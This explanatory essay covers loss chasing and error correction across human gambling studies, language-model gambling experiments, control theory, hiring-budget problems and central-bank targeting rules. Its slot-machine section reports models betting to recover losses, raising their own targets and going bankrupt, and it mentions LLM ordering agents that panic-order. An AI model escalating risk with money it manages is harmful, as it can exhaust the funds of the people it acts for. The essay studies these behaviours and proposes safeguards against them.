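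People with paper losses tended to bet more in the last round, while those who had paid their losses tended to bet less. This difference is hard to justify, because paying changed neither the odds nor the final earnings at stake. The extra betting was not a mistake in itself, since the bets returned about $1.17 per dollar on average.

Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2021) replicated the effect in *Closing a Mental Account* and found it after gains as well as losses. It appeared only with lotteries that offered a small chance of a large prize, probably because a single win in such a lottery can recover several losses, whereas winning an even bet of the same size can recover only one.

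People also fail to foresee how they will respond to gains and losses. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues found that people typically accepted a series of gambles planning to continue after gains and stop after losses, but tended to do the reverse once they were playing. Loss chasing is then also time-inconsistent. The person took the first bet because they expected to stop if they lost, and might have refused it had they known they would go on.

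Some researchers have tried to justify taking more risk after losses by arguing that the behaviour evolved in ancestors who were short of food. Prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choice, holds that people judge results as gains or losses relative to a reference point and often take risks to avoid losses. Houston and Rosenström reject the energy-budget rule as a justification for this pattern. The rule depends on a survival threshold, while a reference point can be any amount a person has in mind.

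### Language models at a slot machine

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) tested six language models on games in which the player loses money on average. They use "addiction-like" to describe a pattern of choices and don't claim that the models feel cravings.

In the slot-machine game, a model started with $100 and could bet or stop. Each bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, for an average loss of 10 cents per dollar. The model either had to stake $10 each time or could choose any stake from $5 to $100. A second game offered a safe exit and three gambles that each lost 10% on average but differed in risk. In some versions of both games, the prompt included an instruction for the model to set its own target.

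The table shows how often each model went bankrupt.

| Model | Slots, fixed stake | Slots, chosen stake | Gambles, no goal prompt | Gambles, own goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21% | 16% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6% | 6% | 33% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3% | 48% | 51% | 68% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 21% | 21% | 42% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0% | 72% | 7% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5% | 11% | 11% |

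Across the six models, asking a model to set its own goal raised the bankruptcy rate in the second game from about 19% to 36%. It also shifted choices towards the riskiest gamble, which had the same average loss as the mildest one. Telling a model to maximize its reward had no clear effect on bankruptcy in this game, so the goal prompt did more than encourage the model to earn money.

Models often raised their targets, though a fixed target could have limited the risk by giving them a point at which to stop. This happened in about 25% to 37% of games with the goal prompt and almost never without it, counting only goals that models stated outright. GPT-4o-mini set a target of at least $500 when it had $200. Claude-3.5-Haiku kept a target of $100 when it was down to $66, writing, "I need to gain $34 or more."

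That sum is the remaining target, and the model calculated it correctly. But the rules attached no value to reaching $100, and every available gamble lost money on average. The model therefore had no good reason to try to make up the shortfall, and the best way to keep as much money as possible was to stop at once.

### Choosing the stake again after a loss

The difference in maximum stakes weakens the slot-machine comparison. A model that stakes $10 at a time needs at least ten losing bets to go bankrupt, while one that may stake $100 can go bankrupt in one. Lee and colleagues therefore tested three of the models with the same maximum stake in both versions, fixing the stake at the maximum in one and allowing any stake up to it in the other. On average, the models still went bankrupt more often when they could choose the stake, by 7 to 45 percentage points depending on the maximum.

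A further experiment with LLaMA-3.1-8B separated the freedom to choose a stake from the freedom to change it.

| Rule | Bankrupt | Average stake | Average number of bets | Bet again after first loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stake fixed at $70 | 2% | $68 | 1.0 | 18% |
| Model chooses once, up to $70 | 5% | $37 | 1.9 | 45% |
| Model chooses every round, up to $70 | 85% | $31 | 15.9 | 100% |
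| Model chooses every round, up to $100 | 80% | $31 | 15.1 | 100% |

The jump from 5% to 85% came with a slightly lower average stake. The model went broke mostly by continuing to bet, not by making a few enormous bets. In terms of Dubins and Savage's problem, it moved towards timid play, which is the worst way to reach a target at bad odds.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from choosing a new stake after a loss. Being able to lower the stake may matter as much as being able to raise it. A model that has lost a fixed $70 bet must risk its last $30 if it bets again, which is a clear reason to stop. A model that can stake $10 may find it easier to continue. Measuring the stake as a share of the balance also overstates deliberate escalation, because that share rises after a loss even if the stake stays the same.

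Other checks make it unlikely that the models went bankrupt only because they staked more in total. Lee and colleagues compared games up to the same total amount staked, and in all 24 comparisons, models that could choose their stakes went bankrupt more often than models that could not. Up to a total of $100, the gaps were only about 4 to 14 percentage points, too small for any single gap to be conclusive with at most 50 games per version. Up to $300, they were about 18 to 33 points.

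The goal effect varied more between models. It was about 24 percentage points in the four models that the researchers accessed through their makers' services, but only 2 points for LLaMA and Gemma together, which could be chance. Those two models still raised their targets much more often when they had set one.

The models' written reasoning sometimes sounded like a gambler's. Claude-3.5-Haiku took three losses in a row as a sign of "a potential cold streak". Mentions of recovering losses were more common with the goal prompt in all six models. But this result comes from a keyword search, which can't distinguish reasoning that favors trying to win the money back from reasoning that warns against it. In one game, GPT-4.1-mini mentioned the temptation to bet more after three losses and then explained that this could use up its funds.

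### Newer tests

All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and most are small or inexpensive versions. Lee and colleagues leave the most capable models to future work, so their bankruptcy rates are weak evidence of what a current frontier model would do.

Other 2026 studies have mixed results. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) had models play poker and gave one player fewer chips than the others. Most models played fewer hands when short of chips, which is the opposite of chasing losses. They also generally became more cautious when it cost more to enter a hand, though some cut back much more than others. Being short of chips differs from having just lost them, so a model that was cautious here could still chase losses elsewhere.

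*Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) compared successive OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, with people in a gambling task. The newer models took more risks and gave losses less weight than equal gains, whereas people usually give losses more weight. Taking more risks overall doesn't necessarily mean taking more after a loss, but the result is a reason not to assume that newer models are more careful.

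In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 gambled while role-playing people in different economic circumstances. The assigned role strongly affected how long it played and how much risk it took, but its beliefs about the game changed little with experience. The emotions and risk ratings it reported also predicted its bets poorly. An agent like this might keep betting after losses because it fails to learn from them, not because it wants to win the money back.

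### Safeguards

Lee and colleagues found that models often went bankrupt even when the prompt gave both the chance of winning and the payout. Among prompts with the same number of added instructions, bankruptcy rates were only 5 to 8 percentage points lower when the prompt included both figures.

It helped much more to tell the models outright that the game lost money on average and that stopping at once was best. When models could choose their own stakes, this instruction cut the bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2% for Gemini, from 15% to 0% for Gemma and from 82% to 47% for LLaMA. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this test, with or without the instruction. LLaMA's remaining 47% is a reason not to rely on instructions alone.

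A limit is safer if the agent can't change it. With bets that lose on average, the best limit is usually not to bet. If the agent has to take some risks, the designer can fix the stake, or a schedule of stakes, before the first result. LLaMA rarely went bankrupt when it had to keep its first choice, which directly supports this approach. A fixed schedule may still include larger stakes after losses, if the designer has calculated them from the odds and the target.

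Limiting the size of each bet helps prevent bankruptcy. In the game with three gambles, raising the fixed stake from $10 to $70 increased the bankruptcy rate from about 6% to 47%. But an agent can still lose everything through many small bets, so it also needs a limit on its total losses. Such a limit doesn't improve the odds for a gambler who doubles the stake after each loss, but it caps the total loss at a known amount.

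The agent also shouldn't be allowed to raise its own target. Lee and colleagues didn't test targets set by someone else, so their results don't show that this rule would prevent the extra bankruptcies. The doubling example gives a separate reason for the rule, because each new target requires another round of losing bets. If a higher target is needed, someone other than the agent can approve it and set a new limit on losses.

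Settling losses before the next decision may help people avoid taking more risk. Imas's participants bet less after handing over the money they had lost, although the replication suggests that this works only for some kinds of bet. A trading firm could close each day's account and have traders justify new positions based on their current funds. An AI agent might receive its current balance without the history of its gains and losses, but this could hide evidence that the odds are worse than expected. A separate monitor could keep the history and check whether the forecast still holds.

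Designers can also remove the reason to gamble by deducting marks in proportion to the shortfall. If an agent gets full marks for 100 units and none for 99, the scoring rewards desperate risks when it is behind. If it loses one mark for each missing unit, a gamble with the same average result as a safe option offers no advantage, and one with a lower average is worse. When falling slightly short really does count as failure, as with a debt that must be repaid in full, designers should say so in the instructions and specify how much the agent may risk to avoid it.

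## Correcting errors and overcorrecting them in control systems

The five-round agent can compensate for earlier luck without gambling, by aiming higher or lower. Engineers call this *feedback*, in which a system measures its result, compares it with a target and adjusts its next action. Feedback can do harm even when it adds no risk, and engineers have studied when this happens.

### Steadier totals, less steady rounds

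Offsetting each error in the next round makes the total steadier but individual rounds less predictable. From the second round on, the amount the agent receives includes both a correction for the last error and a new error, so the variance of a round rises from 1 to 2.

The agent can reach the same total more gradually by dividing the remaining amount by the number of rounds left. If it receives 4 in the first round, it needs 11 more over four rounds, so it aims for 2.75 in the next. It offsets a quarter of the first error in each remaining round, then a third of the second error, half of the third and all of the fourth. The variance of the last round is then 1/16 + 1/9 + 1/4 + 1 + 1, or 2.42.

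| Policy | Variance of rounds 1 to 5 | Sum | Variance of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No compensation | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Offset each error in the next round | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Spread each correction over the remaining rounds | 1, 1.06, 1.17, 1.42, 2.42 | 7.08 | 1 |
| Correct only in the last round | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4.13 | 8.13 | 1.125 |

Spreading a correction over several rounds reduces variance because variance depends on squares. Correcting a 1-unit error in one round adds 1 to the sum of squares, while correcting it in four equal steps adds only 4 × 1/16, or 1/4. But the corrections accumulate at the end, so someone who needs a predictable last round would prefer the agent to offset each error immediately.

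In a long task, the agent can instead correct a fixed share c of its running gap each round, where the gap is the difference between the total it has received and an average of 3 units per round. The variance of the gap settles at 1/(c(2 − c)), and the variance of the amount received in a round settles at 2/(2 − c).

| Share corrected each round | Variance of the running gap | Variance of a round |
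| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/4 | 2.29 | 1.14 |
| 1/2 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 1/2 | 1.33 | 4 |

Correcting by more than the whole gap makes both figures worse. If the agent corrects by twice the gap, each correction creates an equal gap in the other direction, and new errors accumulate without limit.

The pattern of luck also affects how much compensating disturbs individual rounds. If every round brings a windfall, an agent that offsets each error receives 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3, which is closer to its plan than the 4 it would receive every round without compensating. If windfalls and shortfalls alternate, each correction pushes in the same direction as the next round's luck, so the agent receives 4, 1, 5, 1 and 5, whereas an agent that ignored the errors would receive 4, 2, 4, 2 and 4.

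Under a general law in control theory, the Bode sensitivity integral (also known as the waterbed effect), feedback that reduces slow errors must amplify faster ones, or the reverse, for a broad class of systems. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) quotes the engineer Gunter Stein's name for this law, "conservation of sensitivity dirt". If the system is unstable without feedback, the amplification must outweigh the reduction.

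### Deming's funnel

The statistician W. Edwards Deming used a funnel to warn managers against correcting every error. A marble drops through the funnel onto a sheet of paper marked with a target, rolls a short way in a random direction and stops. *Tampering Dynamics*, by Georgantzas and Orsini, describes four rules for aiming the next drop. The last column assumes that the marble's own scatter along one axis has a variance of 1.

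| Rule | Where to aim the funnel next | What happens | Variance of the 100th drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Keep it over the target | Stable scatter | 1 |
| 2 | Move it from its present position to offset the last error | Stable but wider scatter | 2 |
| 3 | Start from the target and move to offset the last error | Ever wider swings from side to side | 100 |
| 4 | Put it over the spot where the last marble stopped | The marble wanders away | 100 |

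Rule 2 is the same as offsetting each error in the next round, and the variance doubles for the same reason. In Georgantzas and Orsini's example, someone comes into a conference room from the hallway, feels hot and turns the thermostat down. Someone else arrives when the room is at its coolest and turns the thermostat up. By evening the temperature has varied more than if nobody had touched the thermostat.

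Deming called such corrections *tampering*. The Deming Institute lists examples from management, such as changing policy after the latest staff survey or adjusting a quota to match current output. Adjusting the quota resembles Rule 4, because each new target is based on the last result, including the part due to luck.

Each drop in the funnel experiment counts separately, as with a per-round goal, so the experiment doesn't show that compensation is wrong in general. If only the sum of the errors mattered, so that a centimetre to the left cancelled a centimetre to the right, Rule 2 would be much better than Rule 1.

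The lesson also depends on errors being independent. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objects that independent errors are uncommon in continuous industrial processes, where active control has worked very well for decades. In a chemical plant, for example, a disturbance often persists, so today's error helps predict tomorrow's.

Rule 2 reduces variance only if disturbances persist enough for the correlation between successive ones to exceed 0.5. Under this rule, each result is the difference between two successive disturbances. If their correlation is ρ, the variance of the results is 2(1 − ρ) times what it would be without correction. Correction therefore doubles the variance when disturbances are independent, makes no difference at a correlation of 0.5, and removes 80% of the variance at 0.9.

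When errors are independent, improving the process helps more than improving the correction. The Deming Institute's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)* reports on a classroom catapult test in which variation was greatest when volunteers adjusted their aim to hit the target. Variation fell significantly when they stopped the catapult from moving and launched it the same way each time. The five-round agent might likewise do better by looking for a source with less variation, if it has that option.

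### Correcting a constant bias

Suppose the agent receives on average 0.5 units less each round than it intends, and doesn't know it. Without correction, it ends up 2.5 units short on average. If it offsets each error in full, it receives an average of 2.5 in the first round, then intends 3.5 and receives an average of 3 in every later round. It then ends up only 0.5 units short on average, however long the task lasts.

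The agent has achieved this by adding up its past misses and aiming higher as long as they add up to a shortfall, without working out the bias. Engineers call this *integral action*. It is the I in *PID control*, which combines responses to the present error (proportional), the accumulated error (integral) and the expected future error (derivative). *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, in which 97% of regulatory controllers used PID.

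Responding only to the latest error leaves part of the bias in place. Suppose the agent aims for 3 plus half of the last round's shortfall. Its receipts settle at 2.67 on average, because it aims higher only while it is still falling short. If it added the whole shortfall, it would be following the funnel's Rule 3, and its receipts would never settle.

Åström and Murray give a simple proof that integral action removes the whole bias. If the agent's intention settles at a constant level, the accumulated error must have stopped changing, which can happen only if the current error is zero. The proof doesn't require a model of the process, but it assumes that the system settles.

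The error that built up in the meantime remains, and Åström and Murray show that it is inversely proportional to the strength of the integral response. With a bias of 0.5, an agent that corrects a share c of its running gap ends up 0.5/c units behind, which is 0.5 if it corrects the whole gap and 2 if it corrects a quarter. To close the remaining gap, it has to estimate the bias and allow for it separately.

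Integral action can help even an agent with a per-round goal. With a bias of 0.5, an agent that never corrects has an average squared miss of 1.25 per round, of which 1 comes from luck and 0.25 from the bias. If it corrects a tenth of its running gap each round, the bias eventually disappears and the variance rises only from 1 to 1.05. Deming's warning therefore applies most strongly to large corrections of a process that is already on target.

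### When the agent is already at its limit

An accumulated error can also grow while the agent cannot correct it. Åström and Murray simulate a car with its cruise control set to 20 metres per second. After five seconds, the car reaches a hill so steep that it slows down even at full throttle. The controller, meanwhile, keeps adding up the error.

The car is back at its target speed after 25 seconds, but the accumulated error is so large that the throttle stays fully open. The car goes well over the target and settles only after about 40 seconds. Engineers call this *integrator windup*.

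The same thing can happen to an agent that should receive 3 units every round and can intend at most 6. Suppose its source is shut for four rounds and then works perfectly. If the agent keeps a full record, it is 12 units behind when the source reopens and needs four rounds at 6 units to catch up. If it caps the recorded shortfall at 3, the most it can offset in one round, it returns to normal after one round.

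| Record | Rounds 1–4 | Round 5 | Rounds 6–8 | From round 9 | Total after 8 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 0 each | 6 | 6 each | 3 each | 24 |
| Capped at 3 | 0 each | 6 | 3 each | 3 each | 15 |

Besides capping the record, a designer can stop the agent from adding to it while the agent is at its limit. If a sudden change in the target caused the problem, the designer can raise the target gradually. Åström and Murray use *back-calculation*, in which the controller compares the throttle it commanded with the throttle the engine can deliver and uses the difference to reduce its record. In their simulation, this prevents the large overshoot.

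Whether to apply any of these remedies depends on the goal. A driver who has to arrive on time has reason to make up time after the hill, but a driver who only wants to keep to a set speed doesn't. A household that can use only 3 units a round has no use for 6. But if it needs 24 units by the end of round eight and can store them, the agent should keep the full record, because a capped one would leave out 9 units that the household still needs.

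### Acting on old measurements

So far the agent has seen each result before choosing again. Suppose it receives a windfall of 1 unit in the first round and has no good or bad luck after that. Each round it tries to offset its whole running surplus, but it may learn of that surplus late. The table shows the actual surplus after each round.

| Information and response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
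| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On time, corrects everything | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One round late, corrects everything | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Two rounds late, corrects everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| One round late, corrects half | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.13 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

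With a delay of one round, the agent first sees the windfall in round three and correctly intends 2. In round four it sees the surplus from the end of round two, which was still 1, so it intends 2 again and falls short. It later overcorrects this shortfall in the same way, so the total keeps swinging forever after a single piece of luck. With a delay of two rounds, the swings grow.

If the agent corrects only half of the surplus, the swings die out. It can do better if it remembers the corrections it has already made. In round four, it would take the surplus it sees, subtract the unit it gave up in round three, find nothing left to correct and go back to intending 3.

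People often forget this step. In the *beer game*, a classroom exercise, four players act as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory, and must meet customers' demand at the lowest total cost. Goods arrive some time after a player orders them. Small changes in demand lead to large swings in orders further up the chain, which is called the *bullwhip effect*. According to *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026), John Sterman ran experiments with the game and traced the swings to players who ordered again when their stock ran out because they did not fully count the goods they had ordered but not yet received.

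The same paper reports that agents built on language models make this mistake too. Another team found that these agents' orders varied widely between runs of an identical game, and added safeguards such as budget caps to prevent panic ordering. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) finds variation between runs even with demand and stock levels held fixed. Some of the errors such an agent has to correct therefore come from its own earlier choices, and a record of outstanding orders would not remove those errors.

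### Replanning a fixed budget

Keeping count can also help an agent that wants as much as possible but has a limited budget. In the *multi-secretary problem*, an employer interviews n candidates one at a time and can hire up to k of them, aiming for the highest total ability. The employer sees each candidate's ability and must accept or reject the candidate immediately. A policy's *regret* is the average difference between the total ability of the best k of all n candidates and the total ability of the candidates it hires.

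*Uniformly Bounded Regret in the Multi-Secretary Problem* (Arlotto and Gurvich, 2017) compares policies that respond to the number of posts left with policies fixed in advance. Before the first interview, a fixed policy sets the chance of accepting each kind of candidate, and it follows those chances until the posts run out.

Suppose candidates are good, average or poor with equal probability, and there are 10,000 candidates for 5,000 posts. A natural fixed policy accepts every good candidate, half of the average ones and none of the poor ones. After 9,900 interviews, it has made 4,950 hires on average, with a standard deviation of about 50. It therefore has roughly a 16% chance of having no posts left, although about 33 of the last 100 candidates will be good. (Arlotto and Gurvich print a standard deviation half this size, but their argument doesn't depend on it.)

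The effect of luck on the number of hires typically grows with the square root of the number of candidates, and so does the regret. Varying the acceptance chances over time doesn't change this growth rate. Arlotto and Gurvich prove that even the best fixed policy has regret of this order over a wide range of budgets.

Their own *Budget-Ratio policy* divides the posts left by the candidates left. In the example, it applies these rules:

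| Posts left per candidate left | Whom to accept |
| --- | --- |
| Below 1/2 | Good candidates only |
| From 1/2 to 5/6 | Good and average candidates |
| 5/6 or more | Everyone |

If hiring has gone too fast, the ratio drops below 1/2 and the employer stops taking average candidates. On average, each interview then fills only a third of a post, so the ratio rises. If hiring has gone too slowly, the employer takes average candidates too, and the ratio falls. The ratio stays close to 1/2 until near the end, and the policy's regret stays below a fixed limit however many candidates and posts there are.

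The policy compensates for luck in how fast the posts fill, but not for luck in how able the hires have been, because an employer who wants as much ability as possible can ignore the total ability hired so far.

The proof assumes that candidates are independent and that the employer knows how common each of a limited number of ability levels is. The limit on regret also depends on how rare the rarest level is. In an example by Robert Kleinberg, making that level ten times rarer raises the regret about tenfold, if the number of candidates grows enough to match. A fixed policy can be good enough when there are clearly fewer posts than top candidates, because accepting only top candidates then has bounded regret too.

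### Replanning too readily

An agent can track its budget and still respond badly to changes in it. Arlotto and Gurvich examine an earlier policy that recalculates its acceptance chances after every interview. Suppose there is one post for every three candidates, just enough for the good ones. When the ratio of posts to candidates falls from 1/3 to 0.30, this policy rejects a tenth of the good candidates. When it rises to 0.36, the policy accepts 8% of the average ones. The policy fills posts at the right rate but gives some to the wrong candidates, and its regret keeps growing. The Budget-Ratio policy accepts all the good candidates and no others at both ratios.

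Airlines have the same problem when they sell seats on connecting flights at different fares. Bumpensanti and Wang (2018), in *A Re-solving Heuristic with Uniformly Bounded Loss for Network Revenue Management*, prove that an airline that replans after every unit of time can lose revenue in proportion to the square root of the length of the sales period, which is no better in order of magnitude than never replanning. This happens when capacity almost exactly matches the expected demand from some group of customers, so small amounts of luck keep changing the plan.

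The proposed remedy is to replan only a few times, mostly near the end, and to ignore small changes in the acceptance chances. The loss then stays bounded. Replanning early adds little because luck has hardly changed the plan yet and there is plenty of time to correct for it later. The five-round agent that waits until the last round to correct does nearly as well for the same reason.

In *Dynamic Resource Allocation*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2022) found a similar problem when abilities fall into two separate groups. Suppose half of all candidates score between 0 and 0.25, the other half score between 0.75 and 1, and there are posts for half of them. A policy that always matches its cut-off to the number of posts left will accept some candidates from the lower group after slow hiring and reject some from the upper group after fast hiring. Each mistake can lower the total ability of those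 hired by about half a point.

Besbes and colleagues instead keep the cut-off in the gap while the ratio is close to 1/2. With 10,000 candidates left, their policy ignores deviations of up to about 4 percentage points, because luck that small will probably cancel out, and responds to larger ones.

The lowest achievable regret depends on the distribution of abilities. *The Multisecretary Problem with Continuous Valuations* (Bray, 2019) shows that regret grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates when abilities can take any value in a range. Mistakes are then unavoidable, but each one adds less regret as the number of candidates grows. *Tight Lower Bounds for the Multi-Secretary Problem via Bellman Certificates* (Zhang, 2026) proves that when abilities fall in two separate ranges, the best possible growth rate in the hardest cases is the squared logarithm. The table shows roughly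 how much the regret grows when the number of candidates rises from 10,000 to a million.

| Abilities and policy | Order of the regret | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few levels, best adaptive policy | Bounded | None beyond a fixed limit |
| One continuous range, best adaptive policy | log n | 1.5 times |
| Two separate ranges, best adaptive policy | (log n)² | 2.25 times |
| A few levels, best fixed policy | √n | 10 times |

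The employer also doesn't always need to know the distribution in advance. Zhang lists several methods that learn it along the way and still have bounded regret when there are only a few kinds of candidate.

An agent may not need to recalculate its plan. *A First-Order Learning Algorithm for Online Resource Allocation with Constant Regret* (2026) describes an earlier policy that solves the planning problem once, at the start, and then adjusts a price for each resource according to how much of it has been used. For an employer using such a policy, the price of a post would be a minimum ability, and only candidates above it would be hired. If posts filled too fast, the minimum would rise and hiring would slow down.

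## Public rules that carry surpluses and shortfalls forward

Central banks and governments also miss their targets because of luck. Unlike the five-round agent, they usually have to publish in advance how they will respond, so that others can rely on the rule and check whether they follow it.

### Prices

Many central banks use *inflation targeting*, aiming for inflation of 2% every year, which is a per-round goal. If prices rise by 5% one year, the bank still aims for 2% the next, because it treats past misses as "bygones", in the words of VoxEU's *Inflation targeting vs price level targeting*. Under *price-level targeting*, the bank aims for a path of prices that rises by 2% a year. After a year at 5%, prices are above the path, and the bank has to bring them back to it.

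The table shows both responses, with prices starting at 100.

| Response | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Prices after year 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forget the miss | 5% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 111.4 |
| Make it up in one year | 5% | −0.9% | 2% | 2% | 108.2 |
| Make it up over three years | 5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 108.2 |

A bank could also target average inflation over several years, but a strict rolling average can require it to repeat past misses. Suppose inflation must average 2% over every four-year period. After one year at 5%, three years at 1% bring the average back to 2%. In the fifth year, the 5% drops out of the period, so the bank would need another year at 5% to keep the average at 2%, which it would not need under a fixed price path.

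If a central bank doesn't correct its misses from an inflation target, they add up. With independent misses of about 1 percentage point a year, prices will typically be about 5% away from their original path after 25 years. If the bank corrects each miss the following year, prices will typically be only about 1% away. The difference matters to anyone who signs a long contract in money. Svensson (1996), in *Price Level Targeting vs. Inflation Targeting*, compares the uncorrected drift to a world in which the metre shrinks by a random amount each year. People could manage by carrying a card with conversion factors, but they would find it difficult.

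Svensson argues that a central bank can make up for misses without destabilizing inflation. The usual objection is that making up for them does destabilize it, because a high year has to be followed by a low one, as with the five-round agent's receipts.

In Svensson's model, employment depends partly on last year's employment and partly on surprises in inflation, which the bank can use to soften shocks. A bank with an inflation target lets inflation rise when employment is low. Since employment recovers slowly, inflation stays high for years. A bank with a price-level target lets the level of prices rise when employment is low, so inflation is high only while employment is falling. The ratio of the two variances is:

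variance of inflation with a price-level target ÷ variance with an inflation target = 2(1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between employment in one year and the next. The factor is the same as for Deming's funnel when disturbances persist. The price-level target removes 60% of the variance when the correlation is 0.8 and adds 40% when it is 0.3. Employment varies equally under both targets.

The result depends on how well the bank controls prices. If the bank misses its target by accident, the error affects inflation once under an inflation target and twice under a price-level target, because the bank has to reverse it. If such errors add a quarter to the variance of inflation under an inflation target, the correlation has to exceed 0.625, not 0.5, for the price-level target to do better. Svensson also acknowledges that people might set wages differently under a new target, which would change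 the model's figures.

A price-level target can also help a central bank that is tempted to create too much inflation. Suppose the bank wants more employment than the economy can sustain and tries to get it with surprise inflation. People come to expect the inflation, so prices rise faster without any lasting gain in jobs. With a price-level target, the same temptation leaves prices somewhat above the target path but does not make them rise faster on average. Svensson concludes that a society that cares about stable inflation may do better by giving its central bank a price-level target.

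This resembles the investor who can stick to a plan by adopting a fixed wealth target. Vestin reaches a similar conclusion in *Price-level targeting versus inflation targeting in a forward-looking model*, which studies an economy where today's prices depend on expected future prices. In some cases, a central bank that has a price-level target and decides afresh each period achieves the same result as one that has an inflation target and can bind itself in advance.

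Eggertsson and Woodford (2003), in *The Zero Bound on Interest Rates and Optimal Monetary Policy*, argue that a central bank that can't cut interest rates any further should promise to make up for low inflation later. Spending depends on the *real* interest rate, which is the stated rate minus expected inflation. If the stated rate is stuck at zero and people expect 1% inflation, the real rate is −1%. If they expect the bank to make up for low inflation by allowing 3%, the real rate is −3%, and borrowing becomes more attractive. The promise therefore helps during the slump, before the bank has to allow the higher inflation.

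The bank may not want to keep its promise once the economy has recovered, because 3% inflation is then harmful and has no further benefit. The plan is therefore time-inconsistent, and people who foresee this won't expect 3% inflation in the first place. A public price path makes it easier for others to notice if the bank breaks its promise.

Few countries have tried price-level targeting. In 1996, Svensson could name only one explicit case, Sweden from 1931 to 1933. One worry is that wages rarely fall, so a year of falling prices could raise the real cost of labour and put people out of work. Svensson replies that the price path can slope upwards, which makes falling prices less common. The bank can also correct more slowly. In the table, it avoids falling prices altogether by spreading the correction over three years.

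### The Federal Reserve's one-sided rule

The US Federal Reserve in effect adopted inflation targeting in 2012, with an explicit goal of 2% (Federal Reserve, 2025). In 2020 it also promised to make up for some misses. After inflation had been persistently below 2%, it would probably aim for moderately above 2% for some time.

In *Monetary Policy and the Fed's Framework Review*, Powell (2025), the Fed's chair at the time, gives much the same reason as Eggertsson and Woodford. The Fed's interest rate had been stuck near zero for seven years after the 2008 financial crisis, and even a mild downturn seemed likely to bring it back there. If people then came to expect lower inflation, real interest rates would rise and weaken the economy further.

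The promise applied only to shortfalls, so the Fed did not commit to aiming below 2% after high inflation. On its own, such a rule pushes average inflation above the target. Suppose inflation is equally likely to come out 1 point above or below the bank's aim each year, and the bank aims for 2% in the first year. If inflation is 1% that year, the bank aims for 3% in the second year, and the two years average 2%. If inflation is 3%, the bank aims for 2% again, and the two years average 2.5%. Across both cases, inflation averages 2.25%.

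This upward bias can be useful if the misses are usually low. A central bank that can always raise interest rates but can't cut them below zero will tend to undershoot its target, and making up for shortfalls can then bring average inflation back towards 2%. The rule therefore suited the 2010s better than the years that followed.

The Fed also left the size and duration of the correction open. Four years of 1.5% inflation leave prices about 2% below the path. The Fed could have made this up with two years at 3% or four at 2.5%, and its statement didn't indicate which to expect. Brookings' *The Fed does listen* quotes a critic who doubted that such vague wording did much to shape public expectations.

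Inflation then rose to its highest level in 40 years. The Fed raised its interest rate by 5.25 percentage points over 16 months, and in August 2025 it dropped the make-up promise. Powell said that the idea of a deliberate, moderate overshoot "had proved irrelevant" because the inflation that arrived was neither deliberate nor moderate. He also said that the statement's focus on very low interest rates may have made it harder for the Fed to explain its response to high inflation.

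Axios' *Fed's Powell* (2025) reports that some analysts blame the 2020 framework for part of the Fed's delay in fighting inflation in 2021 and 2022. Powell attributes the delay to a forecast, shared by most central banks and private analysts, that inflation would soon subside. Many others made the same mistake, which suggests that the framework's promise to make up for past low inflation was not the main cause, although it may have made the Fed more willing to wait.

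The 2020 statement had also treated employment asymmetrically, promising to respond to "shortfalls" from its maximum level instead of "deviations". The Fed can't measure maximum employment directly, so it didn't want to raise interest rates just because employment looked too high. Powell says some people misread the wording as a promise never to act early against inflation, and the Fed removed it in 2025. The blog post *The FOMC's new policy strategy statement is an improvement* welcomes both changes but calls the revision a missed opportunity.

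The Fed now doesn't try to make up for past inflation misses, whether above or below its target. In the same speech, Powell said tariffs were raising prices and that he expected, as his central case, a one-time rise in the price level. He promised to keep that rise from turning into lasting inflation, but not to reverse it. Reversing a large rise would take a long time. If prices were 10% above their path, a central bank that held inflation 1 point below target would need about ten years to return them to it.

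Powell also argues that inflation fell without a sharp rise in unemployment because people still expected it to return to 2% in the long run. If expectations hold steady even when the central bank leaves past misses uncorrected, the bank has less to gain from correcting them. But steady expectations don't compensate people whose savings or contracts lost value because prices never returned to their earlier path.

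### Swiss and German debt accounts

Governments can't fully control how much they borrow in a year, because tax receipts and spending differ from forecasts. Switzerland and Germany therefore limit planned borrowing and keep an account of how far actual borrowing departs from the limit.

Switzerland's *debt brake* limits federal spending to expected receipts, adjusted for the state of the economy. According to the Federal Finance Administration's *Compliance with the debt brake* (2026), the economy is forecast to run 0.7% below capacity in 2027, which permits a deficit of 653 million francs in the ordinary budget. The planned deficit is 469 million, about 185 million below that limit.

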